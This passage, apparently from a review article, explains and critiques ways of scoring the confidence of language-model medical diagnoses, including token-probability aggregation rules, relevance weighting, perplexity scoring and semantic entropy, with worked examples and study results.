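For free-text answers, it is better to check whether the total probability of a meaning matches how often that meaning is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, a model is calibrated if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the answers.

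The researchers found that base models were often well calibrated in this sense without being trained for it. They explain this using the loss in the table above. Suppose a model's most probable meaning has a probability of 0.70 on a group of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning. If this change is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it.

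To make the change, the model must know which meaning it is likely to express before it has written the first token. For "What is the capital of France?" this is probably easy, whether the answer will be "Paris" or "It's Paris". For a long calculation, the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has done the work. The theory therefore predicts calibration only under certain conditions:

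- The training must minimise cross-entropy loss, as pretraining does. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, also meets this condition.
- The model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers over meanings from the question alone. It need not know which answer is right.
- The questions must resemble the training data. The researchers wouldn't expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where the text that the model learned from is often wrong.

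The mathematical proof covers only part of this argument. It shows that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no change of this kind would reduce its loss. The argument also assumes that pretraining finds every such easy improvement, which is plausible and has partial support.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In more than 650 tests, they compared base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a short phrase or a full sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

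In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and its calibration was much worse. Whether post-training damages calibration therefore depends on the training method.

Reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, but not always overconfident. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder ones. These results are consistent with the experiments on answer tokens, because the 50 samples include many different lines of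 reasoning. In the table for the breathless patient, sampling would estimate the 0.50, whereas the probability of the answer tokens is 0.99.

The findings of Nakkiran and colleagues give little reason to expect calibrated probabilities from the assistants that doctors use. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test medical questions, and these assistants have generally gone through post-training and often reason before they answer.

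### Access to token probabilities and hidden reasoning

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the reasoning setting. Pawitan and Holmes obtained them through OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho obtained them for the newer GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off, though the interface often returned only the most likely token.

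Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, obtained option probabilities for Gemini 3 Flash through an internal Google interface, so outside customers may not have the same access. Google's cloud service provided option probabilities for Qwen 3 235B in reasoning mode, but not for Kimi K2 Think. The Qwen and Kimi weights are public, so a hospital with enough computing power could run either model and record the probability of every token, including those in the reasoning.

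None of these studies reports token probabilities for reasoning that a commercial provider keeps hidden. If a provider returns probabilities only for the visible answer, the user sees $P(d \mid r, x)$ without seeing $r$. For the breathless patient, the user would see 0.99 for "pulmonary embolism" but not that half of the model's possible reasoning led to a different diagnosis.

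## Ways of combining token probabilities within one answer

A hospital that can see every token probability still needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines them into one score for the answer. Different rules can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

In an invented example, a model diagnoses two patients. For the first, it wrongly answers "Takotsubo cardiomyopathy" (a sudden weakness of the heart muscle that often follows stress). The tokens are "T", "ak", "ots", "ubo" and "cardiomyopathy", with probabilities of 0.20, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95. For the second, it correctly answers "Pulmonary embolism", with token probabilities of 0.70 and 0.80.

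| Rule | Wrong answer | Right answer | Higher score | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (sequence likelihood) | 0.18 | 0.56 | Right answer | Doubt at any token is doubt about the diagnosis, and all of it adds up |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.75 | Right answer | Doubt builds up at a steady rate along the answer |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.75 | Wrong answer | Certain tokens can make up for a doubtful one |
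| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | Right answer | The most doubtful token decides |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.80 | Wrong answer | The most certain token represents the whole answer |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the wrong answer is in its first token, as it was in "anticholinergic toxicity". The arithmetic mean understates this uncertainty, because one token out of five can lower it by at most 0.2. Even if "T" had a probability of zero, the other four tokens would keep the mean at 0.78, above the right answer's 0.75. The geometric mean ranks the right answer first, but only narrowly. If "T" had a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.20, the geometric mean would also rank the wrong answer first.

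The product works here partly because the right answer is short. If the model had put "pulmonary embolism" in a sentence with five more tokens at 0.8 each, the product would have fallen to 0.18, the same as for the wrong answer. The minimum would have stayed at 0.70, so it is less affected by harmless words of middling probability. But a single unusual word is enough to lower the minimum, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. If each token has a 5% chance of a low probability for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, about 10% of two-token answers and 64% of twenty-token answers will contain such a token.

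*Functional Entropy* (2026), which studies computer code written by language models, uses the minimum token probability because one low-confidence token may indicate an unreliable answer. That assumption suits code, where a single wrong symbol can break a program. The paper also defines probability margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged over the answer. The margin provides information that the top token's probability alone does not. If "T" has a probability of 0.20 and the second most likely token has 0.19, the model is close to undecided, but if the second has 0.02, "T" is the clear favourite among many unlikely options.

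Some papers use "maximum sequence probability" (MSP) for the measure in the first row of the table, and others use it for the one in the last row. The two measures rank the invented answers in opposite orders, so a result for one can't be used as evidence about the other.

The rules also disagree widely on real answers. Ren and colleagues give the token probabilities for a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model answered "appendicitis" in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999. The product is 0.31, the minimum 0.32, the geometric mean 0.68, the arithmetic mean 0.76 and the maximum almost exactly 1. When the researchers sampled 15 answers, 10 were "appendicitis", which makes 0.67. Asked to explain itself and rate its confidence, the model came to 60 out of 100. (It actually wrote that it would rate the *uncertainty* of the answer as 60,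 and the researchers counted this as confidence.)

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* compared the arithmetic and geometric means of token probabilities over whole responses to mathematics problems, in 15 combinations of model and problem set. The geometric mean had the lower calibration error in 11 of them, including all five on the hardest set, where it cut Llama 3.1-8B's error by about 30%. The researchers suggest that occasional low-probability steps are useful evidence of a mistake. Part of the gain, however, comes from the fact that the geometric mean can never exceed the arithmetic mean, so switching to it lowers the score, which helps whenever a model is overconfident. On the two easier sets, where Llama 3.1-8B's arithmetic mean was already about right, the switch more than doubled the error. When the researchers scored only the tokens of the final answer, the choice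 of mean changed the error by at most 0.007.

### Weighting words by their relevance

All five rules treat "the" and "embolism" alike. In *Word-Sequence Entropy*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in a model's free-form answers to medical entrance exam questions. They deleted each word of an answer in turn and measured how far the meaning changed. Most words made little difference, but these words accounted for much of the answers' total negative log-probability, so a score that adds up every token largely measures uncertainty about words that barely affect the meaning.

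TokenSAR, a method from Duan and colleagues, gives more weight to the tokens that matter. It deletes token $l$, uses a similarity model $g$ to compare the text with and without it, and weights the token's negative log-probability by the difference:

$$R_l = 1 - g(\text{full text},\ \text{text without token } l), \qquad \text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_l \frac{R_l}{\sum_i R_i}\,\log p_l$$

Suppose a model writes "This is probably gout". The relevance shares below are invented, but they show what the method should do.

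| Token | Probability | Share of the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| This | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| probably | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| gout | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The geometric mean is 0.57, mainly because the model could have opened its sentence in other ways. TokenSAR is 0.19, equivalent to a weighted geometric mean of 0.83, which is much closer to the 0.90 the model gave the diagnosis.

This method works poorly on long medical names because it weights each fragment separately. Deleting "T" from "Takotsubo cardiomyopathy" leaves "akotsubo cardiomyopathy", which a similarity model may treat as almost the same text. The token that accounts for nearly all the uncertainty would then get very little weight. If "T" had a relevance share of 0.05, the next three fragments 0.15 each and "cardiomyopathy" 0.50, the weighted mean would be 0.89. The right answer, "Pulmonary embolism", can't score above 0.80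 whatever its shares are.

Wang and colleagues designed Word-Sequence Entropy (WSE) to avoid this problem. At the word level, WSE deletes whole words instead of tokens, and every token in a word gets the word's relevance $R_w$:

$$U = \sum_{w} R_w \sum_{l \in w} -\log p_l$$

If "Takotsubo" has a relevance of 0.6 and "cardiomyopathy" 0.2, the wrong answer has an uncertainty of 1.00. If "Pulmonary" has a relevance of 0.3 and "embolism" 0.6, the right answer has an uncertainty of 0.24, so the wrong answer now correctly ranks as more uncertain. To measure relevance, the method uses the lower of two similarity estimates, one from a general similarity model and one from a model that judges whether one text implies another. The researchers used the lower estimate because neither model was specially trained in medicine, and either might rate every deletion as harmless.

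Adding up the negative log-probabilities of a word's tokens matters as much as finding the word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people check model answers, averages them instead, after dropping punctuation and formatting, and shades each word on the screen according to the result. This gives "Takotsubo" an uncertainty of 0.34, although the model gave the whole word a probability of only 0.19. A display set to highlight words above 0.5 wouldn't mark it.

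Relevance measures how much a word contributes to the meaning of the text, rather than how likely the word is to be wrong. Repetition can also distort this measure. Deleting any one word from "Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung" leaves the diagnosis clear, so every word may seem unimportant. Other methods choose the important words differently. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes one called Focus, which weights tokens by keyword importance and by the type of thing they name.

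### How much the weighting helped in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested WSE on five sets of free-form medical questions, using seven open models of about 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B. These models are now old, but few other studies have compared ways of combining token probabilities within one answer on so many medical datasets.

The baseline, predictive entropy, adds up the negative token log-probabilities in each of five sampled answers and averages the totals. TokenSAR and word-level WSE do the same with weighted totals. Combined WSE also treats an answer as more certain if it resembles the other four. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven models.

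| Dataset | Predictive entropy | TokenSAR | Word-level WSE | Combined WSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| PubMedQA | 0.603 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.653 |
| MedQuAD | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.615 |
| MedQA | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.542 | 0.584 |
| MedMCQA | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.554 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.595 | 0.624 |

Weighting the words accounts for about half of the improvement from 0.563 to 0.624, and comparing the answers accounts for the rest. The gain from weighting is also inconsistent, since both weighted scores did worse than the plain sum on PubMedQA.

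Results differed more between datasets than between methods. Predictive entropy was at chance on MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, but reached 0.70 on COVID-QA. This is probably because COVID-QA and PubMedQA supply a passage to answer from, while the other three datasets do not. A model may give high probabilities to words that the passage supports. On the datasets without a passage, it has to rely on what it learned in training, and its probabilities hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A patient's case is usually more like these datasets, since the notes contain findings but not the diagnosis.

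The grading method adds some doubt about these results. An answer counted as correct if a similarity model gave it a score of about 0.5 or higher when comparing it with the reference answer. This model is related to the larger one that WSE uses to find important words, so the two may make the same errors.

The choice of grader can greatly affect the measured gain in accuracy. In a further experiment, the researchers sampled five answers to each COVID-QA question and kept the one with the lowest word-level uncertainty. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.2% with the similarity grader, but from 8.5% to 48.8% with ROUGE-L. WSE adds up uncertainty over words, so it tends to favour short answers, and ROUGE-L can favour them too. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from choosing shorter answers.

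### Looking at what the model could have written instead

Relevance weighting still uses the probability of the token that the model wrote, and that probability can be low just because a synonym was available. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to separate the two kinds of doubt. At each position, it swaps the written token for other likely candidates and uses an implication model to judge each new version of the text. Ren and colleagues give the formula as

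$$\text{CCP}_l = \frac{\text{total probability of candidates with the same meaning}}{\text{total probability of candidates with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

Suppose that after "Pulmonary" the model gives 0.60 to "embolism", 0.25 to "embolus", 0.10 to "oedema" and 0.05 to "and". "Pulmonary embolus" means the same as "Pulmonary embolism", and "Pulmonary oedema" contradicts it. "Pulmonary and" does neither, so the calculation excludes it. The score is 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89, compared with a token probability of 0.60 for "embolism".

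This partly corrects for competing phrasings without any sampling, but only where the phrasings differ by one token, so it can't account for "A clot has travelled to her lungs". Tokens that are fragments of words also cause problems. If the main alternative to "T" is "P", for pneumonia, the swap produces "Pakotsubo cardiomyopathy", which is not a disease. An implication model can't reliably judge that text, and the swap doesn't show that pneumonia was the model's main alternative.

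Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes a different comparison, between the token's probability with the patient's case $x$ and its probability without it:

$$\text{PMI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)}{P(y_l \mid y_{<l})}$$

(Ren and colleagues invert the fraction, which reverses the sign of the logarithm.) The ratio suits medical names because predictable spelling cancels out. "ubo" is almost certain after "Takots" whether or not the prompt describes a patient, so its ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero.

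The method is closely related to Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing wordings, and it also favours rare names. Suppose that without the case the model would give "T" a probability of 0.001, "Pulmonary" 0.02, and "embolism" after "Pulmonary" 0.40. The case has then made "Takotsubo cardiomyopathy" 200 times more probable and "Pulmonary embolism" 70 times. The logarithms sum to 5.3 for the wrong answer and 4.2 for the right one, so the rarer name scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 1.1 and 2.1, which puts the right answer first, but only because its name has fewer tokens.

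### Scoring the diagnosis words alone

Leaving filler out of the calculation is a more direct way to deal with it. Bentegeac and colleagues did this on exam questions by using only the probability of the answer letter. With free text, a program must first find the words that name the diagnosis.

*EVADE* (2026), a diagnostic system that works through a case in stages, takes the geometric mean $c_p$ over the tokens of the answer and mixes it with the model's stated confidence $c_v$:

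$$c = \lambda c_v + (1 - \lambda)\,c_p$$

The developers choose the weight $\lambda$ on separate development data. Mixing helps only if the two scores are wrong on different answers. If the model also output a confidence of 0.90 for "Takotsubo cardiomyopathy" and 0.80 for "Pulmonary embolism", an equal mixture would give 0.81 and 0.77. This would rank the wrong answer, Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, first, even though the geometric mean alone ranked the two correctly.

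In *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models photographs of patients' faces, and the models listed 50 possible genetic diseases for each. The researchers calculated perplexity over the disease names, excluding the formatting around them. This gives one score for all 50 names, so it can't show to which disease the model assigns the highest probability. The probability of each name also depends on the names before it.

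Low perplexity in such a list may have little to do with the patient. The lists still overlapped substantially when the researchers replaced the photograph with another patient's, and the models' first choices were concentrated on a few diseases. A list that a model writes for almost everyone could be very predictable even if it doesn't fit the patient. For diseases with fewer than six patients in the database, 0.57% to 1.35% of the lists contained the right diagnosis, while a single list of 50 randomly chosen diseases contained it for 8.15% of the same images.

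### A separate model as the scorer

One model can calculate token probabilities for a diagnosis that another model made. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score diagnoses from GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2. This method can score output from systems whose token probabilities aren't available, but the score measures how predictable a diagnosis is to the small model, not how confident the original model was.

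The researchers took 392 published case reports and removed the assessment and diagnosis from each. In 2023, each of the three systems had listed ten possible diagnoses for every case. The researchers gave the small model each case followed by the words "The final diagnosis is" and calculated the perplexity of each candidate diagnosis over its own tokens only. Physicians had already marked the candidates right or wrong by clinical meaning, so a correct diagnosis in unusual words could still count. Two physicians agreed on 88.9% of the marks, and a third settled the rest.

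Right diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, compared with 133.3 for wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.666 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.689). Perplexity therefore gives some information about whether a diagnosis is right, but whether it could help a doctor choose within one list depends on what it is compared with. The table covers only lists that contained a right diagnosis. Its last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often the original system had put that diagnosis first.

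| Source of the list | Lists | Right diagnosis below the mean wrong one | Below the median wrong one | Below every wrong one | First in the original list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 340 | 89.4% | 74.1% | 24.1% | 62.9% |
| Bard | 269 | 88.1% | 68.0% | 23.8% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA2 | 214 | 91.1% | 70.1% | 25.2% | 42.1% |

The high percentages in the first column may be misleading, because a few extreme values can raise a mean a great deal. For example, four wrong diagnoses with perplexities of 10, 20, 30 and 1,000 have a mean of 265. A right diagnosis with a perplexity of 40 is far below that mean, even though three of the four wrong ones have lower perplexity. The right diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in only about a quarter of the lists. This is more than the one in ten expected from a random order, but sorting GPT-4's lists by perplexity would have moved the right diagnosis out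 of first place far more often than into it. Hirosawa and colleagues also conclude that perplexity shouldn't be used alone to reorder a list.

### Word frequency, length and overlap

Even the modest AUROC of 0.666 may not come entirely from the match between patient and disease. At least three features of a diagnosis's wording can affect its perplexity:

- Common words tend to be more predictable than rare ones in any text, so an everyday name has an advantage over an unusual one.
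- Long names benefit from averaging over their predictable fragments.
- Words that already appear in the case description are easier to predict in the diagnosis.

One case in the study involved lung inflammation caused by a type of cancer drug called an immune checkpoint inhibitor. The right answer, "Immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated pneumonitis", had a perplexity of 19.0, compared with 30.7 for "Infection", the wrong answer with the lowest perplexity. The case description presumably named the type of drug, which would have made the first half of the right answer easy to predict. This is partly justified, since the drug is a real clue to the diagnosis, but perplexity can't separate the effect of the clue from the effect of repeating words in the description.

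Hirosawa and colleagues tested how far such features could explain their result. The share of a diagnosis's words that also appeared in the case had an AUROC of 0.570 alone. A statistical model using several features of the wording but not perplexity reached 0.639. Perplexity alone reached 0.671, and combining it with those features reached 0.694. Perplexity therefore adds some information, but the wording features did nearly as well without it. In a model that adjusted for these features, the odds that a diagnosis was right still rose by 36% for each one-unit fall in its average negative log-probability.

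The adjustment is incomplete because the researchers estimated word frequency from the list of candidate diagnoses rather than from the small model's training text. For future work, they propose a better control that scores each diagnosis after another patient's case. If the correct diagnoses still had lower perplexity, the advantage would have to come from their wording.

Published cases may also be unusually easy for this method. Authors write them after they know the diagnosis, so the description may contain hints that ordinary notes would lack. The reports appeared in 2022, so the small model may have been trained on some of them. However, some "wrong" diagnoses in these lists were reasonable possibilities that a doctor would want to rule out, which makes the separation look worse than it is.

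### Twenty-seven scores on three open-ended datasets

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest medical comparison of these rules. They tested 27 scores: ten based on token probabilities within one answer, thirteen that compare several sampled answers, and four that ask the model about its own answer. The ten included the arithmetic mean, the maximum, perplexity, mean token entropy, TokenSAR, CCP and two versions of PMI.

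The researchers took 171 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and turned them into conversations with a doctor. They also used 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 licensing-exam cases from MedQA with the answer options removed. The models diagnosed each case six times, first from a single sentence or exchange and then from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information.

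The same rule could work well on one dataset and fail on another. With Llama 3.1, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 on MedQA and 0.501 on DDXPlus, which is about chance level. The table shows the score the paper selected as the best of each kind. The last column is MedConf, the researchers' own method.

| Model and dataset | Token probabilities | Several answers | Stated confidence | MedConf |
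|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | not tested | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | not tested | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | not tested | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.690 |

Stated confidence did better than token probabilities on both sets of conversations but much worse on the exam cases. In older results on lettered questions, token probabilities did better in every model. The newer results don't support a general rule in favour of either measure.

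The researchers attribute the instability of token scores to long, specialised terms, but these can't be the whole explanation because the MedQA cases have them too. The format may also matter, since an exam case is a polished report written to point to one answer, while facts emerge piecemeal in a conversation.

Results also differ between this study and that of Wang and colleagues, although both tested MedQA questions without options. Predictive entropy, calculated by adding up log-probabilities over five answers, was at chance in one study. Mean token entropy, calculated by averaging entropy within a single answer, reached 0.766 in the other. The studies also used different models and graders, so a figure for "entropy on MedQA" means little without the formula, model and grader.

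The invented example may understate how well the arithmetic mean works. Ren and colleagues describe its discrimination on DDXPlus as excellent and that of the maximum and of entropy as much worse. But their comparison table lists PMI as the best token score on that dataset, with an AUROC of only 0.593. If PMI was the best, the arithmetic mean scored no higher than 0.593, which isn't excellent by any usual standard.

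### Correlations based on six points

Ren and colleagues also report correlations between confidence and accuracy as the models received more information, many of them very high. For Llama 3.1, perplexity had a correlation with accuracy of 0.978 on MedQA but only 0.508 on DDXPlus. The correlation for stated confidence varied less, at 0.972 on MedQA, 0.895 on MediTOD and 0.870 on DDXPlus.

Each of these correlations is calculated from six points, one for each level of information. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and one unusual level can change it a lot. Accuracy also rises as the model is given more information about the patient, so any score that rises with the amount of information will correlate strongly with accuracy, even if it doesn't distinguish the patients the model misdiagnosed from those it diagnosed correctly.

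On DDXPlus, for example, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.989 with accuracy but an AUROC of 0.682. For Llama 3.1 on MedQA, mean token entropy had a lower correlation than perplexity (0.905), yet the paper selected it as the best token score. The AUROC is more relevant to a doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis. But if the researchers calculated it by pooling all six levels, even the AUROC would partly reflect the ability to recognise that a case was incomplete.

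### Checking the diagnosis against the evidence

MedConf does not use token probabilities. After the model makes a diagnosis, a search program retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia. The model uses them to list the expected findings and labels each one as strong, moderate or weak evidence. It then compares the list with what the patient has said, marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.

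The patient with "appendicitis" reported nausea and fever but didn't mention pain or tenderness in the lower right abdomen, both of which count as strong evidence. The model gave a confidence of 30, far below the token probabilities' arithmetic mean of 0.76. The lower confidence is appropriate because the patient described only three common symptoms.

In the table above, MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six rows, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. It also had access to medical references, which the other scores did not, so the comparison doesn't show that stated confidence is better in general. When the researchers removed the retrieved passages, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus fell from 0.772 to 0.670, the same as ordinary stated confidence. (The main comparison gives MedConf 0.722 for that combination, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

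Averaging token probabilities with the arithmetic mean did have one advantage over ordinary stated confidence, because the resulting score changed much less when the researchers added a reworded copy of one or two exchanges to a conversation. The copy added no new information. For each case, the score's standard deviation averaged 15% of its average value, compared with 48% for stated confidence and 12% for MedConf. A stable score isn't necessarily a good one, since a score that was always 0.8 would have no variation.

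In a final test, a model questioned a simulated patient until its confidence score passed a threshold, then gave its diagnosis.

| Score | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 5.20 | 24% |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 18.00 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.04 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.84 | 36% |

With the arithmetic mean, the model stopped asking questions after about five utterances and was right least often. This score can be high for any diagnosis whose name is easy to complete, so relying on it risks stopping too early. The threshold may also have contributed, because the arithmetic mean tends to be high from the start. A stricter cutoff might have kept the model asking questions for longer.

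## Comparing several sampled answers by meaning

A score calculated within one answer can't show what the model would have written on another run. Suppose a model diagnoses the breathless patient with "pulmonary embolism" on one run and "pneumonia" on the next. Each name may have high token probabilities, but the disagreement shows that the model is uncertain of the diagnosis. The reasoning can also differ between runs, and the token probabilities of one final answer don't measure that variation.

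Sample consistency, the simplest score based on repeated runs, is usually the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy uses the same answers but also accounts for how the remaining answers are divided. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues tested a revised version on more models and question sets a year later.

### How semantic entropy works

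The calculation has four steps:

1. A program asks the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1, a setting at which the program picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. (They also excluded very unlikely tokens. Lower temperatures favour the most likely ones.)
2. A language model checks whether pairs of answers imply each other in the context of the question. Answers that do go into the same group, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
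3. The program adds up the likelihoods of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all the groups.
4. It calculates the entropy of the resulting shares.

If $\tilde P(y \mid x)$ is the length-normalised likelihood of answer $y$ and $C_i$ is a group, then

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in C_i} \tilde P(y \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{y \in C_j} \tilde P(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

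The division in step 3 is necessary because length-normalised likelihoods can add up to more than 1.

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, doesn't use token probabilities. It replaces each group's share of the likelihood with its share of the answers, $n_i / M$, where $n_i$ is the number of answers in the group and $M$ is the total number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed it because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time.

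Here are both versions for ten invented answers about the breathless patient, all worded differently.

| Group | Wordings | Answers | Sum of likelihoods | Share by likelihood | Share by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | "Pulmonary embolism", "Acute pulmonary embolism", "A pulmonary embolism", "Pulmonary embolus", "PE", "A blood clot in the lung" | 6 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Pneumonia | "Pneumonia", "Probably pneumonia", "This is pneumonia" | 3 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
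| Heart attack | "Heart attack" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | | | | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The standard version gives 0.71 nats and the discrete version 0.90. Both would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing. The discrete version would reach its maximum of 2.30 if every answer meant something different. Counting each wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30 here. Sample consistency is 0.60.

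Semantic entropy is calculated for a question rather than for any one answer. A doctor who saw only the "heart attack" answer would get the same entropy as one who saw "pulmonary embolism". Farquhar and colleagues therefore generated one more answer at a low temperature to estimate the model's best answer, and marked that one right or wrong.

The earlier formula from Kuhn and colleagues averages the negative logarithm of the group probabilities, giving every group equal weight. With the shares by likelihood in the table, it gives 1.66 instead of 0.71, because the single "heart attack" answer counts as much as the six for embolism. Values from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale.

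Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of the model's full distribution. A diagnosis that the model gives a probability of 0.10 will be missing from all ten about 35% of the time.

### How much of the gain comes from grouping

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models gave one-sentence answers to 400 questions from each of five sets. One set, BioASQ, covers the life sciences, and the others cover trivia, general knowledge, Google searches and simple arithmetic. GPT-4 marked the answers.

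Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for string entropy. Two other methods did about as well as string entropy: asking the model whether its own answer was true and using the probability of the reply (0.698), and training a classifier on the model's internal representation of the question (0.687).

The string entropy in this comparison already used length-normalised likelihoods, and both entropies used ten answers, so neither a correction for length nor a larger sample can explain the difference of about 0.10. That leaves the grouping by meaning as the explanation. The discrete version supports this because it performed about as well as the standard one, although it ignores token probabilities. Most of the useful information therefore seems to lie in how many answers fall into each group.

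Kuhn and colleagues had already tried an even cruder score, the number of different meanings among ten answers from a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Meanings per question, right answers | Meanings per question, wrong answers | AUROC, number of meanings | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On TriviaQA, the number of meanings did nearly as well as semantic entropy. It did much worse on CoQA, where the model usually gave only one or two meanings. The number of answers in each group also matters, because a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both count as two meanings, but the second is a much stronger sign of doubt.

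Kuhn and colleagues also tested the average word overlap between the sampled answers, which measures agreement without grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy did better on both question sets, so comparing the words of several answers is not enough. Its lead over length-normalised string entropy grew with more samples. This makes sense because a reworded answer adds information only if the program groups it with other answers that have the same meaning.

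These results justify using the method for short factual answers, but they come from old models, and only one of the question sets is close to medicine.

### GPT-4o on questions about women's health

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested the method on exams for specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025). The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers removed the answer options and reworded the questions for short answers. The final analysis in the journal version included 1,670 questions.

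GPT-4o answered each question ten times at temperature 1 and got about half the questions right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, discrete semantic entropy 0.75 and perplexity 0.62. At a temperature of 0.2, where the answers vary less, the three figures fell to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.58. The discrete version lost the most, probably because it gives the same score to every question on which all ten answers agree.

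The advantage over perplexity was larger for long answers than for short ones.

| Length of the answer | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 characters | 82–88% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Over 60 characters | 36–38% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The figures for short answers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for semantic entropy runs from 0.74 to 1.00, and the width of the accuracy intervals suggests a sample of about 33 answers, of which only four to six would have been wrong. The results for long answers rest on more data, and they fit the tendency of averages such as perplexity to hide uncertainty in long answers.

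This comparison favours semantic entropy in a way that Farquhar and colleagues' comparison did not, because perplexity was calculated from one answer and semantic entropy from all ten. Part of the difference between 0.76 and 0.62 may come from using more answers rather than from comparing their meanings. Calculating length-normalised string entropy over the same ten answers would have shown how much.

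The researchers also used the two scores to predict the correctness of answers chosen in different ways. For perplexity, they graded the answer with the lowest perplexity of the ten. For semantic entropy, they graded the answer with the lowest perplexity in the largest group. If two or more groups tied for largest, they counted the question as wrong.

That last rule favours semantic entropy. If all ten answers name different diseases, the entropy is at its maximum and the question counts as wrong, even though one of the answers is correct. If five answers say embolism and five say pneumonia, the question also counts as wrong, whichever disease the patient has. Perplexity has no such advantage, because its chosen answer can still be right. The effect on the results may be modest, since the two rules gave nearly the same accuracy (50% and 51%). Still, a fair test would use both scores to judge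 the same answers.

### What the specialists found

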